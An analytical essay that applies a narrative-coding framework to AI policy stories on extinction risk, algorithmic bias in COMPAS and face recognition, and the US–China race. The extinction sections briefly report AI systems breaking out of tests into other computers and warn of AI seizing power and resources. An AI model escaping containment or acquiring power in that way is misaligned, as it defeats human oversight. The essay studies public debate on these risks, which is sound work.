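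Coxon wants companies and countries to coordinate, which "may require" a temporary ban on making models more capable. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Over 1,000 experts had already asked for a six-month pause in March 2023, Fortune (2023) reported.

Other narrators blame the competition between companies more than the companies themselves. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. "This is not about one particular company", he writes. Bengio said at a summit in Copenhagen in 2026 that even companies "led by people with goodwill" must copy their rivals or disappear (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*).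 If that is right, replacing a bad executive with a good one achieves little, and only rules that apply to everyone will help. Since the competitors are in several countries, this version of the story often ends in a treaty. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio compares the necessary guardrails to nuclear arms controls.

At the Security Council, however, Bengio told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped. He said the race "is not a law of nature" and results from choices the companies made. Both accounts can be true, since a company can choose to enter a race that then limits what it can do. But a coder would record competition as the villain in the first account and the companies as the villains in Bengio's. The accounts also lead to different demands, because a trapped company needs someone else to release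 it, while a company that races by choice can stop on its own.

In the fourth version, a person wants the catastrophe. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio mentioned "crazy people" who might like to see humanity disappear. Such a person could download a powerful, openly released model and remove its safety training. Biological weapons are the usual example. Hendrycks included them in a list of dangers in 2023, according to *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023). *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an international ban on AI bioweapons at the same Security Council meeting.

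A terrorist who uses AI to design a virus has not lost control of the AI, so this version is a borderline case of the extinction story. Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists also means keeping them in fewer hands, which could concentrate power, and Bengio's speech listed that as a global threat alongside misuse and loss of control. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, instead urged countries to promote open-source models. Coders should record the misuse version separately, because a reader who accepts it may want policies that a reader worried about concentrated power would resist.

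### When the company is both villain and hero

Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Security Council to set safeguards for the technology their own companies build. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Altman as warning, "We could lose control of the future to AI."

AI companies can be villains or heroes in this story because the same act supports either role. A company that builds a dangerous system is a villain if nobody should build it, but it may be a hero if somebody is bound to build it and this company would be the most careful. Coxon attributes the second view to people at Anthropic, who "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Whether they are right depends partly on what competitors would do if Anthropic stopped.

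The double role can also change a score. Suppose a coder counts each character in Coxon's thread once and treats AI as a tool. The villains are OpenAI and Anthropic, and the hero is the group of lab researchers whom Coxon urges to "call for different conditions". The devil-angel score is (1 − 2) / (1 + 2), or −0.33. But Coxon also hopes American labs will agree to slow down together. If the coder records those labs as a second hero, the score rises to 0.

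An AI company's role in the story affects the moral. If the company is only a villain, the obvious remedy is to stop it, and if it is only a hero, the remedy is to let it win. A company that is both usually recommends rules for everyone, which it can support without slowing down alone. Governments then become responsible for acting first. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, accepted that responsibility at the UN and said the executives were right that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, refused it and rejected any "new global governance structure". When an important government declines to act, the companies remain free to carry on.

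Bengio answered the companies: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Both sides can cite Anthropic's record. It has removed a pledge to halt development if it can't control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), though it also said recently that it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Dropping the pledge is consistent with either a company that would lose too much by stopping alone or one that would rather not stop.

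Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly to Coxon's posts. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was "trying its best" but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In his account, the victim is everyone, the killer is AI, and Anthropic is a hero that is not clearly on track to succeed. These remarks propose no policy, so on their own they are not a policy narrative. Stanciuc took them as evidence of a trap rather than hypocrisy. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, is much less charitable and argues that the industry imposed the extinction story.

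### Who is left to be the hero?

If the companies can't be relied on, the rescuers have to come from elsewhere, and Bengio turned to the companies' employees in an open letter on October 8, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026). He begins by confessing that his own research helped create the danger and that "motivated reasoning" kept him from facing it for years. The narrator is therefore partly guilty but has changed sides, and readers can do the same by resigning. The chief executives are the villains. Bengio doesn't expect governments to regulate in time, which may be why he asks individuals to act, whereas the UN speech two weeks earlier had called for licensing, compulsory insurance and international agreements.

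In the letter, Bengio also presents LawZero as a place where progress is possible and tells readers that it lacks "time, and people like you". He is recruiting for his own organization, and a coder should record the narrator's side as a hero. Readers have mostly Bengio's word that LawZero is on a path to a solution.

Insiders who agree about the danger have drawn different conclusions about what to do. Coxon left the industry. Benton decided to join METR, an independent organization that tests the safety of AI systems. Hubinger was still at Anthropic when he replied to Coxon. Bengio and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). In their version of the story, the hero is that regulator, which doesn't exist yet.

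For Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, the heroes are elected governments. On November 30 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The statement that his office published, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), asks countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong.
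- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The unnamed bad actors are the nearest thing to a human villain. The companies come across as worried partners. Burnham asks them to be transparent and offers them the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), the prime minister tells the committee that people in the labs had themselves said that "intervention is needed".

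Coxon's posts and Burnham's statement therefore describe much the same danger but reverse the emphasis. Coxon has no government to speak for and accuses two companies by name. Burnham leads a government that wants to host an international agreement and needs the companies to cooperate with its testers, so he has good reason to avoid insulting them. A coder would find an angel shift in Burnham's statement, but that reflects the job of a prime minister at least as much as any judgment about who is at fault.

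### The case its tellers make

The people who tell this story argue roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build AI far more capable than any human, and they already use AI to speed up the work. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what its makers want. Weaker systems have already broken out of tests and into other people's computers. A much stronger one could, in Coxon's words, "acquire real power and resources", and people might be unable to take them back. Competition discourages any one company from stopping. Society could not learn from extinction as it normally learns from its mistakes, so the precautions have to come first.

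The early steps have good support from a source that doesn't sell AI. In a letter to Burnham dated November 29, the AI Security Institute wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) cites a figure from the letter on how much work AI now does: OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. The institute believes that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it says it is highly uncertain.

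The step from losing control of an AI system to human extinction has much weaker support. The passages Burnham read from the letter warn of "potentially significant consequences for harm" but do not mention extinction. Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents", for which better security practice may be a more achievable first step. But Dinaburg declined to predict the future. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne was less reassuring and pointed out that existing defenses were built to stop human intruders, and that thousands of coordinated agents are a different kind of intruder.

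Numbers such as Hubinger's 10% are personal judgments, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a better estimate. Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no ten-year limit. A mean so far above the median indicates that a minority gave very high figures. The people telling this story reply that they don't need certainty. Bengio told the Security Council that the future "remains uncertain and debated" and based his case on how severe the harm would be. That is a reasonable argument for precautions, but it doesn't by itself show which precautions would work.

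### A victim who is everyone

The potential victims in this story are all of humanity, but extinction hasn't happened and would leave no survivors to describe it. By contrast, Robert Williams, a victim in the story about algorithmic bias, could describe his arrest and sue the city of Detroit. People who tell the extinction story often focus instead on particular people who might be harmed. Bengio described humanity as a car speeding into fog with his own children and grandson inside, then imagined a mother in Shanghai and a father in Chicago who want the same things for their children. Choosing one parent from China and one from the United States also makes a political point, because those two countries have the most to agree on.

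The villains in this story are also victims. The executives whom Coxon accuses would die along with everybody else, which makes it hard to tell the story as one of plain greed. A narrator has to explain why intelligent people would risk their own lives, and the usual explanations are competition, self-deception or a belief that they can manage the danger. This may be one reason why narrators so often turn from the companies to the race between them. Making everyone a victim also complicates the scope of conflict, because investors and users may gain a good deal before they lose, and they have reasons to doubt the ending.

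Speakers also have to borrow images for a harm that hasn't happened. At the UN, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI both to the atomic bomb and to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020, well before ChatGPT. The researchers labeled stories of AI surpassing humans and taking over "existentially spectacular", and the scholars blamed such extremes on the media, science fiction writers and large technology companies. These were the opinions of 25 people and not a count of stories, but they show that these scholars associated the extinction story with those groups before prime ministers began to tell it.

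The incidents of 2026 gave narrators real events to cite. Coxon calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", which makes it the opening of the extinction story. Dinaburg treats the same attack as a complete story about computer security, in which a company is the victim and the moral is better safeguards. Coders should therefore record harm that has occurred separately from harm that the narrator predicts. Otherwise a count of "AI harms" will mix a break-in that investigators can examine with a predicted extinction. If governments impose a pause and no catastrophe follows, such a count also won't show whether the pause worked or there was never any danger.

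## Who are the characters in the story that algorithms treat people unfairly?

Three cases gave the bias story its present form: an investigation of a program that predicted crime, a test of software that analyzes faces, and the arrest of Robert Williams. All three have Black victims, but who is to blame varies from case to case.

### A score, a photograph and an arrest

In the spring of 2014, 18-year-old Brisha Borden and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, in a Florida suburb and dropped them when a woman ran after them. The previous summer, 41-year-old Vernon Prater, who had served five years for armed robbery, shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, gave Borden, who is Black, a risk score of 8 out of 10 and Prater, who is white, a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and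 Prater was in prison for another theft.

*Machine Bias*, published by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica in May 2016, begins with this pair. ProPublica's reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who faced no new charges, COMPAS had labeled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did face new charges, it had labeled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

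The villains are the formula and Northpointe, the for-profit company that sold it and kept the calculations secret. The harm is inadvertent. None of the 137 questions behind the scores asks about race, but Northpointe's co-founder said it was hard to leave out factors that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, without losing accuracy. The reporters are among the heroes of their own story. The attorney general had asked the US Sentencing Commission to study risk scores. It didn't, and the reporters write, "So ProPublica did." The moral is mostly implied. A law professor states it most clearly, saying that risk scores should be barred unless both sides can see the data behind them.

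The percentages are much better evidence than the pair. COMPAS also gave high scores to plenty of white defendants who stayed out of trouble, so a reporter could have found pairs that suggested the opposite. It is also unclear whether the score hurt Borden. A judge raised her bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000, and she spent two nights in jail, but he couldn't recall whether the score had influenced him. The dataset also overstated reoffending because of an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the two-year rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, but finds little effect on the error rates that the story depends on.

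*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Existing test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned faces. In one of them, only 4.4% were darker-skinned women, so a program could fail badly on those women and still get an excellent overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women in these photographs and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

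The villains in this story are skewed collections of photographs and companies that failed to check their products on everyone. The heroes are outside auditors, and the moral is to test software separately on each group. The 34.7% is an error rate for guessing a person's gender, not for matching a face to a name, and it describes software from 2017. But the paper also warned that a confident mistake in analyzing security footage could lead to a wrongful accusation.

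Detroit police made that mistake less than two years later, when they arrested Williams in January 2020. By his account, a detective compared him with the picture and said the computer must have got it wrong. His lawyers blamed the detectives for trusting the computer. Williams is an easier victim to defend than Borden because he had taken nothing. That may help explain why advocates tell his story so often, and why researchers later used it in an experiment on legislators.

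### One arrest, four villains

A narrator can blame at least four different parties for what happened to Williams, and each choice leads to a different remedy.

If the story casts the data as the villain, nobody meant any harm, and engineers can fix the problem by collecting more varied photographs. This is the easiest remedy, and it doesn't require the police to change what they do. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 police departments that found officers were more likely to run face searches on Black people. Even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, it would still produce more false matches among the people police search for most.

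When the company is cast as the villain, the remedy is audits and disclosure, and the heroes are regulators or independent testers. The causal mechanism depends on when the company sold the product. A company that sold a flawed product before anyone had measured the flaw caused harm inadvertently, but one that kept selling it after 2018 without checking looks closer to reckless.

If the villain is the police force, the quality of the software matters less, because officers chose to treat a possible match as proof. Courts and civil rights lawyers then become the heroes. Narrators who think officers were careless will want the Detroit settlement's rule against arrests based on a match alone, while those who think no police force can use the tool safely will want a complete ban.

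The fourth villain is an unequal society. Police have long patrolled Black neighborhoods more heavily and made more arrests there, so more Black people appear in their records, and software trained or run on those records repeats the pattern. None of the NPF's four causal mechanisms fits this version well. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that some technologies "transcend the simple categories" of intended and unintended, because the conditions that favor some groups over others were in place long before anyone used the technology. The remedy is wider reform, which is the most ambitious moral of the four. It is also the hardest to act on, because Williams could sue Detroit for what happened to him but had no one to sue for the history of American policing.

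All four accounts can be true of the same arrest. Advocates still have to choose which to emphasize, because a legislator who has just voted for better training data may feel the problem is solved.

### What governments say about bias

Ulnicane and Aden (2023) include that quotation from Winner in *Power and politics in framing bias in Artificial Intelligence policy*. They started with 49 documents on AI from governments, international organizations, think tanks and consultancies in Europe and the United States, and closely read those that discussed bias in any depth. They describe two framings. In the technical one, bias is a flaw that better data and algorithms can remove. In the social one, it comes from history and unequal power, and fixing it requires changing who controls the technology.

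The technical framing also allows the roles to be reversed. Some of the documents suggest that AI could detect and reduce human prejudice, for example in screening job applicants. The algorithm is then the hero and the biased recruiter is the villain. Ulnicane and Aden struggled to find concrete examples of AI removing bias in the documents, though they allow that such cases may be difficult to detect.

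The documents traced bias to old inequalities, a workforce of mostly male and well-paid developers, poor data and weak regulation. They recommended audits, new rules, training and more diverse hiring, but the researchers found "hardly any recommendations" for dealing with structural injustice itself. In NPF terms, many of these texts cast society as a villain but propose a moral that addresses a lesser villain.

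Ulnicane and Aden call the technical framing powerful but don't report how many documents used it, and they openly prefer the social framing. The documents they discuss date mainly from 2016 to 2018, before most of the current laws on AI. Their study is a useful guide to the range of arguments made in those years, but it is weak evidence of how common each argument was then or is now.

### Advocates' advice on telling the story

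*Affirmative Futures*, a message guide for campaigners on technology and justice, casts profit-seeking billionaires as the villains. It describes a "dystopian, frictionless technology future" that they "are trying to force on us". Buolamwini and Gebru are among the eight people it lists as having helped to develop its narrative. The guide says "This is about money, pure and simple", and attributes unfairness to the deliberate pursuit of profit, whereas the 2018 story about skewed photographs attributed it to an oversight.

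The guide recommends a human villain because, if campaigners say that generative AI is the problem, the public may blame the software or its users instead of the companies. It advises campaigners to "name Big Tech as the party responsible" and to make the problem they describe match the solution they propose. This is sensible advice for a campaign, but it means that campaigners may choose a villain as much to suit the remedy they want as to reflect their analysis of the cause. The guide also lists phrases to avoid repeating, including "If we don't own the future, China will", and accuses companies of using distant dangers to distract from present ones.

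The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, describes the same difficulty but proposes a different solution. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the public thinks in terms of "bad actors, not rigged systems". People assume that technology is objective, so when it does harm they blame whoever misused it and see little need to regulate the industry. The institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) therefore advises advocates to describe bias as systemic, "not a glitch or a bad-actor problem", and to say that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" the inequality already in its data. It also recommends mentioning corporate control, but as part of a structure of power.

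A speech about greedy billionaires could therefore reinforce the habit of mind that the FrameWorks Institute wants to break, though it would at least blame the industry. The available tests don't settle which approach works better. FrameWorks surveyed 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, and some of the messages it tested blamed government failure or corporate profit. It compared each message with no message, and none of the messages it lists from the first two rounds named billionaires. *Affirmative Futures* grew out of discussions with leaders in the field and reports no tests.

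One of the institute's sample messages also shows how simplifying a story can introduce errors. It says that health insurers treat low past spending as a sign of high risk, which excludes Black patients from extra care. But in the best-known real case, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described in 2019, the software treated low spending as a sign of good health, so it underestimated how sick Black patients were and offered them less help. The victims are the same in both versions, but a regulator who relied on the sample message would look for the wrong fault.

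### Was the score unfair?

Northpointe replied to ProPublica that COMPAS was fair, because similar shares of Black and white defendants with a high-risk label went on to reoffend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right, since they were measuring different things. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows how this can happen:

| | Group A | Group B |
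|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | 50, of whom 30 are rearrested | 25, of whom 15 are rearrested |
| Labeled low risk | 50, of whom 10 are rearrested | 75, of whom 15 are rearrested |
| Labeled high risk among those not rearrested | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Labeled low risk among those rearrested | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

In both groups, people labeled high-risk have a 60% chance of rearrest and people labeled low-risk have a 20% chance, so the labels are fair by Northpointe's definition. But among people who are not rearrested, members of Group A are more than twice as likely as members of the other group to be labeled high-risk, which is the kind of unfairness ProPublica complained about.

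Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is almost unavoidable. They considered three conditions. A score should mean the same thing in each group (calibration), people who will be rearrested should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who won't. Let p be the share of a group that will be rearrested, y the average score of those people and x the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p:

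p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, and therefore (1 − p)·x = p·(1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless x is 0 and y is 1, which means the score predicts everyone perfectly. No real score does that, so whenever rearrest rates differ, at least one of the conditions must fail. This holds for human judges as well as software.

The theorem weakens any version of the story in which unequal error rates are enough to blame the programmer. But somebody still has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept, and in Broward County neither the defendants nor the public could see how the company had built its score. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from reducing one gap by widening another. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a search among models that came within 1% of the best one on its training objective,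 which found one whose error rates differed by no more than 5% between any two subgroups.

The other weak point in Northpointe's defense is that p measures arrests, not crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups comes from policing. They find that models like COMPAS make the racial bias in the data worse, and that correcting for it need not make predictions of violent crime less accurate. The strength of this objection depends on how much of the gap in arrests is due to policing, which we can't determine from arrest records alone.

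The best case for the bias story is that researchers have measured large gaps in systems that companies sold and officials used, that the people affected often couldn't inspect or challenge the results, and that some of the gaps were easy to reduce. None of this requires a programmer who meant harm. The best reply is that the alternative to a biased score is usually a biased person. ProPublica itself notes that American judges relied on instinct and prejudice for two centuries, and that judges in Virginia who used a risk tool sent nearly half of nonviolent offenders to alternatives to prison. It also cites a study of about 35,000 federal offenders, which found that the higher average scores a different tool gave Black people were not due to bias. Finding a gap in an algorithm's results therefore doesn't show that a court would be fairer without it.

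### When "woke" AI is the villain

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, is also a story about biased AI. The victims are people who receive distorted answers, including white people whose achievements one model reportedly would not celebrate. The villain is the ideology of diversity, equity and inclusion, which developers allegedly built into their models. The president is the hero, and the moral is that federal agencies should buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. At least one of the order's complaints is well founded. In early 2024 Google's Gemini changed the race of historical figures in pictures, and Google apologized and suspended the feature.

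In December 2025 the White House budget office gave agencies until March 2026 to put these principles into their purchasing policies. The label "woke" has since spread to matters unrelated to how software treats racial groups. In February 2026 Trump applied it to Anthropic during a dispute over whether the military could use the company's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Resistance to equality measures also exists in Europe. Ulnicane and Aden note objections to gender equality in AI policy at the highest level of the European Union.

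Executive Order 14365, also from December 2025, makes state regulators the villains. It warns that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination may force AI models to produce "false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. In the invented example, this could mean lowering Group A's false-alarm rate to Group B's 14%. An official would then have to move about 29 of Group A's 50 high-risk members to low risk, although about 17 of those 29 would be rearrested. A low-risk label would then mean a 35% chance of rearrest in Group A and 20% in Group B.

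That reduces accuracy if the arrest records are sound. If they reflect biased policing, some of the original labels were false, and the change may correct them. The Colorado law, as passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination but did not require equal error rates. A badly designed rule against discrimination could therefore have the effect the order warns about, but not every such rule has to.

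## Who are the characters in the story that America must beat China?

China is the chief villain in the story that America must beat China on AI. The heroes are American companies and the government that backs them, and the victims are Americans, or the free world, if China gets ahead. State regulators, the villains of Executive Order 14365, have a small part.

OpenAI told a short version of this story in March 2025, when the White House was collecting advice for its AI plan. The company warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes the line in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), along with remarks by Vice President JD Vance at a summit in Paris. Trying to overtake a rival is not wrong in itself, so a narrator who wants to cast China as a villain rather than a competitor has to say what China would do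 with a lead. Vance said that "some authoritarian regimes" had stolen AI and used it for military power, surveillance and propaganda. But he named no country there, so a strict coder would record China as the villain in OpenAI's text but not in that passage of Vance's.

American companies are heroes partly because they are American. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, uses the term "AI nationalism" for the belief that these companies promote the country's culture, values and interests by building AI. One speaker cautioned against "adopting the Chinese model approach". Sam Altman of OpenAI brought small businesses into the story. The analysis objects that it is odd to cast the largest technology companies as champions of small business, because they buy AI start-ups or hire away their founders.

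Narrators disagree about how much a country would lose by coming second. The introduction to PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026) repeats a popular description of AI as this century's "space race". The Soviet Union mainly lost prestige when it lost the race to the moon. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues' *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a much darker comparison by Dan Hendrycks, who organized the 2023 statement on extinction, and two co-authors. They liken a country that alone has superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. Voters might pay for more research to avoid losing prestige, but they might accept almost anything to avoid being conquered.

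A few American commentators don't cast China as the villain. On a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, the writer Sebastian Mallaby suggested that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilizing, because the only country to drop atomic bombs did so when no other country had them. But that is a single case, and the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, when both had nuclear weapons.

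### One rival, four remedies

People who agree that America must win recommend very different policies.

| Moral | Who draws it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who argues that democracies need better models than China's | China can't soon make or buy equivalent chips elsewhere |
| Subsidies | Congress, which set aside $52 billion for chip factories in 2022 | Companies won't build enough factories at home without help |
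| Light regulation | Vance, and supporters of a ban on state AI laws | Safety rules slow American companies enough to matter |
| Tighter security | Anyone who takes Vance's point about theft seriously | Spies could otherwise carry off an expensive lead |

The third remedy makes domestic regulators a second villain. In Paris, Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the United States would lose to China without the ban, but it did not become law. Unlike China, the regulators in these texts do harm unintentionally, by restricting American companies.

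Export controls are regulation, and so are rules that make companies guard their models. In the race story, an official who stops a chipmaker from selling to China is a hero, but one who makes the same company test its products for safety may be a villain. A codebook with a single entry for "regulators" would not capture this difference. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, combines two of the story's remedies when he calls for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this phrase as an example of the American narrative.

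### From a board game to chip subsidies

Boine (2026), in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, traces the story to the Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, which shocked Americans into spending heavily on science and space. Boine argues that the memory of Sputnik shaped how American policymakers understood Chinese AI, and through them the law.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in China, where the authorities banned live media coverage of the match. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google China, called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", and in 2018 *Wired* cited him in an article about an "AI Cold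 War".

Official language followed in 2021, when a commission created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt reported that the Go defeat had "shocked other nations into action" but not the United States. The commission warned about America's dependence on chips from Taiwan and recommended large federal investment. Congress passed chip subsidies in 2022, then authorized up to $2 billion a year in military grants for Taiwan, where one company makes most of the advanced chips.

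Boine thinks the Cold War analogy made export controls seem natural and cooperation on safety seem naive. According to Boine, China's 2017 plan never mentioned the United States, and Canada had announced a strategy with similar ambitions four months earlier without alarming anyone in Washington. American efforts to contain China then gave Beijing a reason to become self-reliant, which looked like racing and so reinforced the story.

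The comparison with Canada is the best evidence in the essay, because Canada and China had roughly the same ambition. But Washington could have reacted differently simply because Canada is an ally and China claims Taiwan, not because of the Sputnik analogy. The rest of the argument relies on the order of events and the wording of public documents. Officials plainly used the analogy, including the commission, which admitted that the United States and China "are not operating in parallel lanes" as in the space race. It is harder to say whether the analogy changed any votes. The commission also worried that a natural disaster could cut off the supply of chips, which would be a reason to build chip factories in America even if China had no interest in AI.

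### Coding a remark by Trump

In September 2026, reporters asked President Trump about slowing AI down, a day after Amodei had called for it and Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" and added that "whoever wins AI wins". He didn't say who the negative forces were, so a coder who listed Amodei, usually one of this story's heroes, as a villain would be guessing.

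By November Trump sounded more accommodating. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) dates his interview to November 8, five days after Republicans lost both the House and the Senate. The interviewer asked whether America should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Trump called the dangers manageable and was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). "I don't mind guardrails," he said, but he did not want regulation to leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions.

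| Element | In Reuters' account | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | China has no such restrictions | A disputed fact that the narrator treats as settled |
| Victim | The United States in "a deep second position" | The country, if the policy goes wrong |
| Villain | Regulations that go too far, perhaps China | Depends on the codebook |
| Hero | Perhaps Trump and the Democrats who would work with him | By implication |
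| Plot | A contest in which one side could tie itself down | Possible decline |
| Moral | Guardrails, unless they cost too much ground | Conditional regulation |

The devil-angel score for this remark depends almost entirely on the coder. A coder who counts excessive regulation as the only villain and sees no hero gets −1. One who also counts China as a villain, and Trump and the Democrats as heroes, gets (2 − 2) / (2 + 2), or 0. One who treats China as only a competitor and regulation as part of the moral finds no heroes or villains, so there is no score.

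A yes-or-no question about support for regulation would capture the moral of this story badly, because Trump accepts guardrails on a condition. Taken literally, his phrase "a deep second" would permit a narrow second, but in September he had said he wanted to keep America's lead. Reuters noted that the level of safeguards he would accept was unclear, and two legislators could agree with his remark and still vote on opposite sides of every bill.

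### The same interview in a Chinese newspaper

China's *Global Times* (环球时报), a newspaper under the Communist Party, covered the interview the next day in *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), roughly "Trump's latest position on AI". The article reports that Trump also said the contest is between the United States and China, with "no other rival". It then quotes Xiao Qian, a deputy director of Tsinghua University's institute for the international governance of AI, who assigns the roles quite differently.

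In Xiao's account, many American technology companies have a "winner takes all" mindset and complain that regulation holds back innovation. Members of the American public oppose new data centers and want stronger rules, but it is unclear whether Washington will act on their concerns. China has built a fairly complete system of regulation, including rules for AI agents and for AI that imitates people. Xiao rejects the American side's portrayal of the competition as a zero-sum game and says it could become a healthy one.

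The companies are the villains here, the American public comes closest to being the victim, and the Chinese regulator is the hero. The regulator's role has changed the most, since it was an obstacle in Vance's version. Xiao's examples show that Trump was wrong to claim that China has no restrictions, but not that Chinese rules slow the development of powerful models, because a rule about how a chatbot presents itself may take its maker very little work to follow.

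A party newspaper has obvious reasons to publish a story in which China is responsible and America is reckless, and one scholar's comments can't represent Chinese opinion. The 2017 plan is better evidence of what the government wanted, at least at the time. Boine describes a plan with China as the hero and no foreign villain, in which China would catch up with the leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and occupy the "commanding heights" by 2030. A coder would probably find an angel shift, although a plan to lead the world implies that other countries will follow, even if it doesn't name them.

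### Is there really a race?

The strongest evidence for a real rivalry is how quickly Chinese models have caught up. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The figure dates from early 2025, so it can't show how close the two sides are now, but Americans who worry about being overtaken do have a real competitor.

Both governments have also acted as if AI were strategically important. The United States has subsidized chip factories, restricted exports and published a plan that describes a race in its first sentence. China set a target date for leading the world in AI. According to research that Abiri cites, it also used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large companies toward AI and other core technologies. The head of Alibaba, one of those companies, has said its primary objective is now artificial general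 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

A rivalry can also be real when neither side wants it. If each government suspects the other might gain a decisive military advantage, each has a reason to hurry and will see the other's hurry as confirming its suspicion. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, so neither government can easily reassure itself.

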